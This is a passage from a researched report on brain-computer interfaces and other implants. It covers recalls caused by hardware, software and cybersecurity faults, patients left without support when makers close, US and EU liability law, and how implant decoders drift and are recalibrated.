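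Advanced Bionics said the problem had led to the removal of fewer than 0.5% of the more than 16,000 devices implanted. That figure probably underestimates how many would eventually fail, because a gradual fault takes time to show and patients may put off another operation. The company then redesigned the implant. Its *Reliability Report Autumn 2021* (2021) gives the share of the new version still working after 18 months as 99.97%. This is encouraging, but 18 months is too short to rule out slow leaks. The FDA closed the recall in January 2023, according to its *Class 2 Device Recall HiResolution Bionic Ear System* (2020), but closing a recall does not mean that every affected implant has been removed.

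### Changes around the electrode

An electrode can perform worse over time because the tissue around it changes, even if the electrode itself does not. In July 2025 the maker of the Reliance 4-Front defibrillator lead began a recall because calcium deposits on the lead's coils could gradually raise the impedance. *FDA recall Z-2327-2025* (AI Analytics, 2025) lists early replacement of the lead as a possible result, and death or the need for resuscitation as the most serious harm.

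BCIs are especially vulnerable to such changes because they need to pick up very faint signals. Dalrymple and colleagues say that electrodes in the cortex often record from neurons less well over time. Electrodes can also move, as happened when threads of Neuralink's implant retracted from its first participant's brain. Regulators may find it hard to decide when a gradual loss of signal becomes a defect, since some loss is normal and recalibration may hide it for a while.

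### Software faults

In May 2024 Abbott told its customers to stop implanting the Liberta RC, a deep brain stimulator that switched itself off about every 50 days after activation. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Liberta RC, Implantable Pulse Generator* (2024) covers 302 units and lists the cause as software design. The interval suggests a counter overflow, because a 32-bit counter of milliseconds runs out after 49.7 days, but the FDA has not confirmed this. A month-long bench test would not have revealed the fault. The FDA lists the device under supplement number 87 to an earlier approval.

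By August, Abbott had a correction that clinics could install wirelessly in about 15 minutes, with stimulation off for about five. Such a fault is much easier to fix than a broken wire, but only if the implant can still receive a signal. Many of the same serial numbers appear in the October 2025 recall for lost contact. Clinic software can also break the connection. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1543-2025* describes a Medtronic programming app that could permanently disable communication with an implanted stimulator if staff followed a particular sequence of steps during surgery.

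Patients' phones can cause problems too. Abbott's Proclaim and Infinity stimulators, which treat conditions such as chronic pain and movement disorders, have an MRI mode that turns off therapy during a scan. According to the FDA's *Abbott Medical Recalls Proclaim and Infinity IPGs*, some patients could not turn therapy back on after they updated the operating system on the Apple device that controlled the implant, updated or deleted the app, or removed the implant from the list of Bluetooth devices.

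Abbott's recall of its Proclaim spinal cord stimulators began in July 2023, and the FDA put it in Class I, the most serious category. Becker's Spine Review's *Abbott Medical recalling Proclaim spinal cord stimulators following 73 injuries* reports that the recall covered 155,028 devices, with 186 incidents, 73 injuries and no deaths. That is about one reported incident for every 830 devices. MedTech Dive says that some patients might need surgery to restore therapy. BCIs that connect to users' own phones and laptops, as the Paradromics implant now can, may carry a similar risk. A routine phone update could cut off someone's only means of communication, and the implant's maker would not control when it happened.

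### Mistakes during surgery

Zhang and colleagues left out recalls caused by human error, so their figures miss an important type of failure. For example, surgeons had placed some rechargeable Vercise Genus brain stimulators under the chest muscle, although the instructions said to put them just under the skin. Boston Scientific's *Submuscular Implantation of Vercise Genus Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) Implantable Pulse Generators* (2024) explains that the muscle can repeatedly press the device against the ribs until a wire breaks. The company knew of ten cases, seven of them at one facility, and the patients reported that symptoms such as tremor had returned.

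The company gave the rate as 0.06% of all products sold. For a patient whose stimulator is under the muscle, the right denominator is the number of devices implanted there. If surgeons had put 2% of the devices under the muscle, the rate in that group would be 3%.

Boston Scientific had no reports of such breaks in devices under the skin, so it had good reason to blame the surgical technique. In its 2024 letter, the company said it was not recalling any product. But in July 2025 it recalled the surgical manual, an action covering 25,260 units, according to RegDataLab's *Z-2558-2025* (2025). If several surgeons make the same mistake, the instructions may be part of the cause.

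### The 2017 pacemaker update

A security flaw can lead to a recall before it harms anyone. In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that profits when share prices fall, published a report alleging that St. Jude Medical's heart devices were open to attack. St. Jude disputed the claims and sued for defamation, according to The Washington Times (2017). Abbott bought St. Jude in January 2017, and that August it released new firmware, the software built into a device, for six pacemaker models.

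In *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that an attacker within radio range could bypass the pacemakers' authentication and send them commands. The attacker could also drain the battery by repeatedly waking the radio. The Accent and Anthem models transmitted patient information without encryption. Researchers had publicly demonstrated attacks, but CISA judged that an attack would require a high level of skill. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported no known injuries among patients with the 465,000 affected devices in the United States.

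The update limited the commands that a pacemaker would accept by radio and protected it against repeated wake-up signals. A health care provider had to install it in person, which took about three minutes. Updates can also fail. The FDA's safety communication reported that in the company's earlier firmware updates, 0.161% of devices had gone back to the old version after an incomplete update, 0.023% had lost their settings and 0.003% had stopped working completely. At those rates, updating all 465,000 patients' pacemakers would result in about 750 incomplete updates, 107 pacemakers with lost settings and 14 that stopped working completely.

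The FDA and Abbott therefore recommended that patients discuss the update at their next regular visit, and advised against removing pacemakers as a precaution. Abbott's medical advisers wanted doctors to consider the age of the device, the patient's preference and how much the patient depended on pacing. For the most dependent patients, they suggested installing the update where staff could provide temporary pacing and replace the pacemaker if necessary.

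This was sensible advice about a single update, when the chance of an attack seemed small. A failure rate that is acceptable for one update may be too high for a device that needs many. If a BCI had monthly updates and each had a 0.003% chance of disabling it, the chance of losing the implant over ten years would be about 1 in 280. The chance of at least one incomplete update would be about 18%. Newer methods may be more reliable, but a maker that plans frequent updates should have to show this.

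According to Nextgov/FCW's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017), Josh Corman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said the pacemaker recall was the first security recall of this kind to affect implanted devices. In October 2025, MedTech Dive reported another security recall, a Class I recall of a controller for Johnson & Johnson's Impella heart pump, again with no known harm to patients.

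### Cybersecurity duties

When Abbott released its update, the FDA's cybersecurity guidelines were only recommendations. Schroder and colleagues explain that Congress made them enforceable in 2022, and that makers applying to market a new device must now describe how its design keeps the device secure, how they will deal with flaws discovered after it goes on sale and how they will inform affected patients.

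Makers must also provide a software bill of materials, a list of all the software components in the device. Implants often contain code that other companies wrote. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used Bluetooth component, for example, the maker can use the list to quickly check whether its implant contains that component.

These duties come too late for many existing implants. Schroder and colleagues put the average lifetime of Class III devices at 10 to 30 years, and older devices often cannot receive software fixes. They want regulators to require update methods that avoid surgery, along with strong authentication, encryption and as little network access as possible. These aims partly conflict, because an implant that accepts updates without surgery needs a connection that an attacker might also use.

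AI allows a further kind of attack, in which someone alters the signals that go into a model so that it gives the wrong output. Schroder and colleagues cite research showing that BCIs are vulnerable to this, and say an attacker would not need direct access to the patient. Encrypting the link between implant and computer would not help if the misleading signal entered before encryption. The evidence so far comes from research demonstrations, which do not show how likely such an attack is outside a laboratory.

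### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Ren and colleagues studied 903 AI-enabled devices and found that makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after FDA authorization. The recalled devices included two of the six implants in the sample. With only six implants, the 95% confidence interval for their recall rate runs from about 4% to 78%, so the true rate could be no higher than for other AI devices, or many times higher.

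In a larger and more useful comparison, makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Brain implants belong to the first group. Such products have more parts that can fail, and their software has to work with all of them.

The study's evidence on clinical testing is weaker than its conclusions suggest. Makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information about such studies had a 39% higher risk of recall than devices with a study. The plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, so this result cannot establish that better testing prevents recalls, though it probably prevents some.

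Software causes a large share of AI device recalls. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls of AI devices cleared through 510(k). It attributed 46% of them to software, compared with 9% of recalls of other 510(k) devices. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since many AI products have no hardware that could break. Companies were still investigating another 23% of the AI recalls, so the final share for software may be higher.

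Software changes, or poor control over them, were the recorded cause of only seven of the 162 recalls. This offers little reassurance about learning devices, because nearly all AI products on the market in those years were locked. The study also excluded devices with premarket approval, the usual route to market for a permanent brain implant.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) attributed 75% of recalls to software. They classified the reasons themselves, while Chen and colleagues used the causes in FDA records, which may explain much of the difference. A few products can also make up a large share of such a count. Of the 113 recalls Lin and colleagues found, across 40 devices, 27 were of a single device.

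Most of the listed software failures were mundane. Systems lost data, flipped images or mixed up patients' scans. A BCI with an excellent decoder could fail in similar ways, for example by loading an old calibration file or sending a message twice.

### What a recall rate measures

A company that monitors its implants closely can have a worse recall record than one that doesn't, even though its patients are safer. Suppose two companies each sell 1,000 speech BCIs, and the same flaw garbles the output of 20 of each company's implants. One company checks every user's accuracy each week, finds all 20 and announces a recall. The other waits for complaints, receives three, treats them as unrelated and announces no recall.

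The AI studies also cannot show whether some devices are more dangerous or their problems are just more likely to be detected. Lin and colleagues found that makers had recalled 39% of devices with reported adverse events but only 4% of those without. Devices with reports may be more dangerous, or they may have more users and more people checking them. Ren, Baruffini and colleagues warn that some problems with heart implants go unreported, while media coverage prompts extra reports.

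The size of a recall is also a poor guide to how serious the fault was. The 2017 pacemaker recall covered 465,000 devices, with no known injuries. The Liberta recall covered 302 stimulators, but apparently all of them would switch themselves off.

Cochlear implant makers publish a more informative figure, the percentage of devices still working after a given number of years. It counts implants that never had a problem as well as those that failed, and companies calculate it by a common standard. BCI makers could do the same, but they would need to agree on what counts as working, because an implant that still transmits signals but can no longer produce intelligible sentences has failed from its user's point of view.

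### Why a recalled brain implant often stays in place

Removing an implant requires another operation, which can be more dangerous than the fault. *Neurostimulation device infection control in China and the United States* cites an analysis of 15,842 deep brain stimulation procedures with an infection rate of 5.0%. It also reports that, for spinal cord stimulators, infections followed 2.3% of first implantations but 4.1% of later operations. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that replacing a pulse generator, which contains the battery and electronics, carries a higher infection risk than the first implantation.

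If surgeons had replaced all 155,028 stimulators in Abbott's MRI-mode recall, a 4.1% infection rate would have meant more than 6,300 infections. The fault had led to 73 reported injuries, and patients could reduce their risk by keeping the Bluetooth connection in place. Even if the true number of injuries was ten times higher, replacing every device would have done more harm than good.

The decision also depends on which part is faulty. A deep brain stimulator's generator usually sits in the chest, so a surgeon can replace it without touching the electrodes in the brain. Removing the electrodes is harder because tissue grows around them, and a damaged lead can break and leave fragments behind. If a BCI's electronics are in the skull, the parts may be harder to separate.

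For some users, the greatest harm from removing an implant would be losing what it does. A person who can communicate only through a speech BCI might reasonably keep one that sometimes gets words wrong, provided they know about the fault and have another way to call for help. Keeping an implant is harder to justify if it can cause seizures or deliver uncontrolled current. A doctor may then be able to switch off stimulation and leave the hardware in place, which avoids surgery but may end the treatment.

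## What patients are owed when an implant fails or its maker closes

A patient who keeps a recalled implant still needs someone to supply spare parts, adjust the settings and tell other doctors what is safe. The maker normally does this. American law has detailed rules for approving implants, but it hardly deals with what happens to patients if the maker closes. It also prevents many patients from suing over an injury, even if the maker is still in business.

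### Second Sight and the Argus II

The Argus II gave a crude form of sight to people with retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease that causes blindness. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a small processor, which reduced it to a 60-pixel pattern. An implant in the eye then stimulated the retina in that pattern. Users could make out contrasts such as the white lines of a crosswalk. More than 350 people received the implant, according to *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022).

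In July 2019 Second Sight, the maker of the Argus II, wrote to users that it would stop producing the implant but would keep supporting them for years. In March 2020 the company ran out of money and laid off most of its staff without telling users. Ross Doerr, who had received his implant in 2019, heard rumors and phoned his vision therapist, who had just lost her job. He said he had learned that lifetime support lasts only as long as the company that promises it.

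Doerr's doctor wanted an MRI scan to check for a brain tumor, but Doerr could not find out whether the scan would be safe. His dentist was afraid even to take an X-ray. Second Sight still had some spare glasses and processors, but it wrote to users about them only after Strickland and Harris began asking questions. Nobody could repair the part in the eye, even when the company was healthy. Barbara Campbell's implant shut down in a New York subway station in 2013, after four years of use, and never worked again.

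By early 2022 Second Sight was planning to merge with Nano Precision Medical, which was developing a drug implant. Nano Precision's chief executive said he was open to supporting Argus users as far as the new company could. Five people had Second Sight's experimental brain implant, the Orion, and it was unclear whether its development would continue.

### Rita Leggett and the NeuroVista trial

NeuroVista, a Seattle company, made an implant that warned people with epilepsy of coming seizures. Kenneally (2021), in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, describes Rita Leggett, who received one in Melbourne in November 2010, at age 49. Sixteen electrodes lay on the surface of her brain. After the system had recorded about half a dozen of her seizures, researchers fitted its algorithm to her. A handheld unit then showed a red light about 15 minutes before a seizure, which gave her time to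 take medication, and the seizures stopped.

NeuroVista ran out of funding in 2013 after spending $70 million on the technology and the trial. Leggett's doctors let her keep the implant as long as they could. But the company would not be there if the battery ran out, a lead broke or the site became infected, so surgeons removed it. Nobody offered her counseling. "I miss my device," she told Kenneally in tears more than six years later.

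The implant worked very well for three of the ten people who completed the trial, but Hannah Galvin was relieved when hers came out. Her unit had flashed constantly, because she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day without knowing it, and she became depressed. Any duty to keep supporting an implant should therefore let the person who has it choose whether to keep it.

Leggett had little real choice. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, see a "regulatory gap" in her case over what sponsors and investigators owe participants after a trial. The consent form is not much help, because people sign it before they can know how much they will depend on the device. *Consent in flux* (2026) argues that removing a BCI that has become part of how its user acts is quite unlike replacing a broken keyboard.

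### What the rules require

When a US trial of a high-risk implant ends, the sponsor must notify the FDA within 30 working days and send a final report within six months. The consent form must state whether treatment or compensation is available for injuries, but the sponsor does not have to offer either. No federal regulation requires the sponsor to keep the implant working, replace its battery or pay for its removal. Wilkins and colleagues report that practice varies widely. Some participants keep a deactivated implant, which may move or make MRI scans unsafe.

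For implants already on sale, a company that closes must give the FDA any records it keeps under a device tracking order. It does not have to stock spare parts, hand over its software or name a successor.

The EU requires more warning. Since January 2025, a maker that expects to stop supplying a device must normally give regulators and its direct customers six months' notice if stopping could cause serious harm. The maker must also keep an implant's technical documents for 15 years after selling the last one, and member states must ensure that regulators can still get them if the company goes bankrupt. European patients receive a card identifying their implant and information about its expected lifetime and precautions for medical examinations, which might have answered Doerr's question about the MRI.

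A sponsor that ends an EU trial early must tell regulators within 15 days. Its trial plan must describe how it will follow participants afterwards, but for implants the stated minimum is only traceability. None of these rules requires anyone to keep an implant working, and a requirement to give six months' notice is hard to enforce against a company that suddenly runs out of money.

### Keeping an implant working without its maker

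An Argus II could work without constant attention from engineers. Terry Byland, who has Second Sight implants in both eyes, still had a working system two years after the layoffs. But a BCI with a learning decoder may need servers, regular retraining and staff who understand it. If the maker closed, neural drift could make the implant useless even if the hardware in the user's head still worked. A decoder that recalibrates itself on the user's own computer would probably last longer.

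Interchangeable parts would make it easier for another company to take over support for an implant. A survey of devices by Lampert and colleagues lists the deep brain stimulators from Medtronic and Boston Scientific as compatible with other makers' leads, in some cases through adapters, so a surgeon might be able to connect a rival's generator to electrodes already in the brain. The survey lists Neuralink's implant as incompatible. A large maker is less likely to go bankrupt, but it can still drop a product. The survey lists Medtronic's Summit RC+S, a research stimulator used in depression and epilepsy, as discontinued.

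Some ethicists want sponsors to keep supporting participants who have benefited, according to Wilkins and colleagues. In the Declaration of Helsinki, an ethical code for medical research, the World Medical Association asks sponsors and researchers to arrange this before a trial begins. The declaration is not law, and a sponsor with no money can do little to keep a promise of support.

A regulator could instead require sponsors to put money in a trust, or buy insurance, before the first operation. Sponsors could also deposit the software and technical specifications with a third party. For a device that learns, the deposit would have to include each user's current decoder and the tools for recalibrating it, and someone would still have to know how to use them.

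One objection to requiring long-term support is that the cost would deter trials. If a small team could keep 15 implants running for $1 million a year, ten years of support would cost $10 million, a seventh of what NeuroVista spent. A start-up would have to raise that money before it knew whether its device worked. The cost per person would be highest in the earliest trials, because 15 users need almost as large a team as 50.

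This is a serious objection to guaranteeing ten years of full service, but a much weaker one to cheaper duties, such as paying for removal, keeping safety information available and stocking spare external parts. Every sponsor could reasonably bear those costs. Longer support may need public money or a fund that all the companies pay into.

### Riegel v. Medtronic

In the United States, a Supreme Court decision about a heart catheter often prevents patients injured by an implant from getting compensation from its maker.

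In 1996, a Medtronic catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery while his doctor was using it to widen the artery. The label advised against using the catheter in arteries like Riegel's, and the doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above the labeled limit of 8. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued under New York law, alleging faults in the catheter's design, labeling and manufacture. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the company.

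The decision rests on a clause in the 1976 medical device law. The clause bars states from imposing any safety or effectiveness requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements for that device. The Court therefore had to decide whether the FDA had set requirements for this particular catheter, and whether New York's injury law imposed requirements of its own.

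In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval sets requirements for a particular device, because the FDA reviews one design for safety and the maker must then follow it with almost no deviation. In an earlier case, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had found that 510(k) review was about equivalence to an older device, not safety, and did not block the patient's claims.

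The Court also held that injury law imposes requirements. A patient can win damages only if the maker has broken a legal duty, so a verdict that a catheter should have been safer works much like a state regulation requiring a safer one. Justice Scalia added that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device has helped. The clause barred the Riegels' claims because they would have held Medtronic to duties beyond those the FDA imposed.

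Justice Ginsburg dissented. Congress had passed the law after failures such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to 16 deaths by mid-1975. Patients had filed more than 500 lawsuits over it by early 1976, yet she found no sign that Congress wanted to stop such suits. She thought the clause was aimed at state approval systems like California's, and she found it hard to believe that Congress would take away injured patients' means of getting compensation without saying so. Justice Stevens agreed with her about the history but voted with the majority because he thought the clause's wording covered lawsuits.

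### The claims that remain

Patients can still bring what lawyers call a parallel claim if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. For example, a patient whose lead fails may have a parallel claim if the company made it with thinner insulation than the FDA approved. But a patient cannot sue simply because the maker misled the FDA to get its device onto the market. The Supreme Court has left the policing of that kind of fraud to the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026).

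Parallel claims are hard to bring because the evidence is often in the maker's files. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims over Medtronic's fractured Sprint Fidelis leads, partly because the patients had not identified a specific breach of the approval. More recently, a magistrate judge recommended dismissing most of the claims against Advanced Bionics over a cochlear implant, according to Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025).

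In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws. A federal court has since found that the ruling leaves intact device makers' protection from some state-law claims, according to *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express-Preemption Defense* (Cooper, Hogan and Blair, 2025).

That protection may also cover implants that reach the market with less evidence. The FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program, which admitted Neuralink's first BCI in 2020, lets makers postpone some clinical research until after approval. In *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*, Johnson (2026) concludes that at least some devices in the program will probably be immune from many lawsuits, and he wants Congress or the courts to loosen that immunity. His argument is convincing for BCIs, because there is less reason to trust the FDA's judgment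 over a jury's if the agency has agreed to wait for part of the evidence.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the same protection applies to devices authorized through the De Novo route (Simon, Shachar and Cohen, 2024, *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*). The question could matter for sentence-completion software sold as a separate, lower-risk accessory.

### Product liability in the EU

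European patients do not face the *Riegel* barrier, because regulatory approval does not by itself protect a maker from liability. The maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a device can count as defective if it belongs to a group with a potential defect, even without proof that the device itself is faulty. Compensation can cover an operation to replace the device.

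A revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older implants generally stay under the previous rules from 1985. The directive also sets December 9 as the deadline for national laws, though Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug & Device Developments of 2025* (2025) gives it as December 6.

The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. A maker that still controls its software can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply an update that safety requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect if the patient shows that it is likely. Harm can include medically recognized psychological injury.

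But under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury, not for the loss of a useful service. If a speech BCI gradually stopped working after its maker closed, the user might have no claim, or nobody left to claim against. Member states may set up funds for people injured by products whose makers are insolvent, but they do not have to.

### Lawsuits over a decoder that has changed

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes how the FDA can authorize a plan that lets a maker change an AI device in specified ways without a new application for each change. It is an open legal question whether the protection in *Riegel* covers a decoder changed under such a plan.

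Bexis (2019), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, argues that if the FDA handles changes to a device within premarket approval, patients cannot ask a jury to decide that the agency's review was too lenient or that a new approval was necessary. He concedes that the courts might have to reconsider the question if the agency created an entirely new kind of review.

Bloomberg Law reported the opposite concern the same year. Some attorneys thought a device that learned enough could become a different product from the one the FDA had approved, and that its maker could then lose its immunity. Lawrence Centola, a product liability attorney, called the question a "gray area". After both articles appeared, Congress wrote change plans into law. This strengthens Bexis's position, because an authorized plan is now a recognized part of the federal system.

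The reasoning in *Riegel* could support either side. A maker can argue that the plan is part of the approval, so a jury that demanded a safer update would be adding to federal requirements. A patient can reply that the Court relied on the FDA's review of a nearly fixed design, whereas here the agency reviewed a method and never saw the decoder that caused the harm. The maker's argument seems stronger if the plan sets precise limits and the decoder stayed within them. If the plan did not address the hazard, it is harder to identify a federal requirement that the patient's claim would add to.

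The duty to warn raises a similar problem. A maker usually meets it by informing the doctor, who is supposed to tell the patient. Bloomberg Law's *Risks for AI Medical Device Makers Under FDA's New Action Plan* questions whether this still works when the doctor no longer controls the device. For example, a neurologist who explained the risks before surgery may not know that the implant's decoder has changed since.

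If a decoder exceeded the limits in its plan, the patient might have a parallel claim, but perhaps only the maker would know which version was running when the injury occurred.

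## How the software in a brain implant changes after surgery

The decoder in a BCI may change many times between two clinic visits, usually to keep up with neural drift. Electrodes can shift, cells around the implant can form a scar (gliosis), and neurons near an electrode can die or move out of its range. Users also change when they tire, practice or find an easier way of doing something. Fan, Hahn and colleagues note in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023) that a neuron's average activity can change within minutes, while the movements it responds to often change over days.

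### A cursor 30 degrees off course

The simplest decoders are linear. They multiply each signal by a weight and add up the results:

output = weights × neural signals

Suppose a cursor BCI has only two electrodes. Electrode A records extra activity when the user tries to move right, and electrode B when the user tries to move up. The decoder sets the cursor's rightward speed equal to signal A and its upward speed equal to signal B. When the user tries to move right at full speed, A is 10 and B is 0, so the cursor moves right at a speed of 10.

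Now suppose the neural code rotates by 30 degrees, so that the same attempt produces 8.7 on A and 5 on B. A frozen decoder still applies the old weights and moves the cursor right at 8.7 and up at 5. The cursor heads 30 degrees off course, with 87% of its speed towards the target and 50% sideways. (These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is why they add up to more than 100%.)

The signals in this example still contain everything needed to work out where the user wants to go, and nothing is broken, so new weights can correct the cursor's movement. If rightward speed becomes 0.87 × A + 0.5 × B, and upward speed becomes 0.87 × B − 0.5 × A, the cursor again moves right at 10.

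A change in average activity can make the cursor drift. If electrode B starts to record 3 extra units whatever the user does, the cursor moves slowly upward even when the user is resting. Software can correct this by subtracting the new average, without any information about what the user intended. A rotation is harder to correct because the software usually needs some evidence of that intention.

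### How quickly frozen decoders decline

Some of the most detailed measurements come from T5, a man with a spinal cord injury who had 192 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) analyzed 73 sessions over five years in which he moved a cursor with a linear decoder. After a gap of one or two weeks, changes in average neural activity typically pushed the cursor off course with 79% of the strength of his own maximum effort, enough to make control almost impossible.

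Correcting the averages did not fully solve the problem. The decoder's median R², the share of the variation in intended movement that its output explained, still fell from 0.39 within a session to 0.21 after one or two weeks. Over the same period, the angle between the best weights for the two sessions grew from 41 to 71 degrees. This angle compares the weights across all 192 electrodes at once and is not the cursor's error in direction.

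T5 also wrote sentences by trying to form letters by hand. Fan and colleagues tested him about once a month for 403 days. A frozen decoder got 26.5% of words wrong on average, compared with 6.2% for one that kept recalibrating. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) reports that a speech decoder got 4.4 percentage points more words wrong without a separate adjustment for each recording day.

Other implants have been steadier. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues followed a man with ALS, known as T15, with four arrays in the speech area of his motor cortex (*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, 2026). On three of them, the pattern of activity during speech stayed fairly similar for more than 18 months. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* describes another man with ALS who used spoken commands for three months without recalibration. His electrodes lay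 on the surface of the brain, and recognizing a few commands is much easier than decoding open conversation.

Wilson and colleagues accept that T5's signals may be unusually unstable. He can be compared with few other people, since Dohle, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, could identify only 80 people worldwide who had received such an implant. A regulator therefore cannot yet assume that any particular rate of drift is normal.

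Drift does not always increase steadily. In a later test, T5 used a decoder whose weights stayed fixed for a month. He took an average of 6.8 seconds to reach a target on day 14 but 3.6 seconds on day 28, presumably because his brain activity had moved back towards its original pattern. Recalibration on a fixed schedule could therefore be too infrequent in some weeks and unnecessary in others.

Software may be able to use neural signals alone to determine when to recalibrate the decoder. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* proposes a way to measure how far neural activity has changed without knowing what the user intended. In two people who used fixed decoders for 142 and 28 days, the measure correlated with changes in cursor performance at 0.93 and 0.72, respectively.

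### Supervised recalibration

In supervised recalibration, the software sets the task, so the correct output is known in advance. A target or sentence appears on the screen, and the system records the user's brain signals as they try to reach the target or produce the sentence. The software compares the decoder's output with the correct one, adjusts the decoder's weights to reduce the difference, and repeats this with more attempts. In the two-electrode case, attempts in a few directions would be enough to reveal the 30-degree rotation.

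Calibration gives reliable labels, but the user has to stop what they are doing. T15 recalibrated his cursor at home every day. With a linear decoder, he gained control in about 2 minutes but spent an average of 16.9 minutes a day on calibration, which would total more than 100 hours over a year of daily use. A later neural-network decoder cut the daily average to 9.2 minutes.

The researchers had trained the neural network on up to 44 earlier sessions, and its weights stayed fixed during the daily routine, which updated only the signal averages and a separate decoder for mouse clicks. The earlier linear decoder had been refitted each day. A user could go through much the same exercise with both systems without knowing that only the linear system changed its movement decoder.

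### Recalibration during ordinary use

Unsupervised recalibration lets people keep using the implant while its software adjusts, but the software must adjust without known correct answers. It can try to find the rotation that makes this week's overall pattern of brain activity resemble last week's. This can fail when the pattern is too symmetrical. For example, activity for movements in every direction may form something like a circle, which looks the same at every rotation.

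Wilson and colleagues instead infer the target from the cursor's path. If the cursor heads steadily for a corner of the screen, the user probably wants something there. Their model gives each possible target a probability, and the recalibration gives more weight to the more probable targets.

In a simulation of 60 days of drift, the simulated user eventually needed 9.6 seconds to reach each target with a frozen decoder. Supervised recalibration kept this to 1.5 seconds, and recalibration on inferred targets did equally well. Repeated alignment took about twice as long because each small error carried over into the next update. When participant T5 tried the methods for a month, recalibration on inferred targets also worked better than alignment for most of that time.

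Inferring the user's target works partly because the user steers against the decoder's errors, and the corrected path shows more clearly where they meant to go. The same method performed badly on old recordings, which lacked these corrections, when the decoder was far out of date.

When someone writes with a brain implant, a language model can infer the intended text, which is needed to retrain the decoder. In the system that Fan and colleagues built, a participant known as T5 attempted to write a sentence, and the decoder, a neural network, turned his brain activity into probabilities for each letter. A language model then chose the most plausible sentence. The system treated that sentence as correct and retrained the decoder to produce it from the same brain activity, mixing in older data so that the decoder did not lose what it had learned. This took about 9 seconds, after which T5 wrote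 the next sentence with the updated decoder.

About ten sentences were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. In a later analysis of the recordings, decoders retrained on the language model's text got 3.7% of words wrong, compared with 2.1% for decoders retrained on the true text. However, T5 was copying sentences from a standard collection of published English, which suits a language model better than private conversation, with its greater share of names, jokes and half-finished sentences.

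T15's speech BCI retrained itself in the background on sentences he had marked as correct. After each sentence, he could correct the text and rate its accuracy by looking at buttons on the screen. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences. He rated 53% as correct immediately, corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that user confirmation can reduce the need for separate calibration sessions, but only if the confirmation is reliable.

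### How a decoder can learn its own mistakes

A woman with a speech BCI might often talk about her sister Maren. When the decoder can't clearly identify the first sound, the language model picks "Karen" because it is a more common name. If the system then trains on "Karen", it learns to decode the brain activity for "Maren" as "Karen". The next time, the decoder gives "Karen" a higher probability, and the mistake is harder to reverse. A check for implausible text would not catch the mistake, because the sentence with "Karen" is fluent.

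Self-training works when the corrected text is more accurate than the decoder's raw output. When Fan and colleagues retrained the decoder on its raw output, without the language model's corrections, it got 19.2% of letters wrong instead of 4.8%. They also deliberately added errors to the training text, and the retrained decoder's errors rose almost in proportion.

If a decoder retrains on text that is too inaccurate, its errors can build up quickly. Zhang, Sabatini and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, tested this on recordings from T15, using a decoder that was trained on only five days of labeled data and then retrained itself on text corrected by a language model. The decoder got 51% of words wrong 71 days after the last labeled session, 87% after 84 days and 99% after 86 days.

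Drift probably caused some of this decline, since it would have harmed a frozen decoder too. The test was deliberately difficult, with little training data and a long gap before self-training began. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which trains the decoder to ignore differences between recording days, did better but still got 72% of words wrong at the end.

The recordings came from the same man whose home system stayed accurate for many months. The two decoders differed in several ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but he used the home system often, and it had confirmed sentences and far more training data. It also held back about a third of new sentences for testing and kept an update only if the update improved results on them.

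That test is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on the user's ratings. If a tired user accepts "Karen" every time, the mistake will appear in both the training and test sentences, and the update will pass. T15 said he pressed the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time, but the researchers could not check this. Unless users correct mistakes, the system also learns mostly from sentences it already decodes well, so it may improve least on the words they need most help with. Occasional prompted sentences, including names and medical terms, would provide an independent check.

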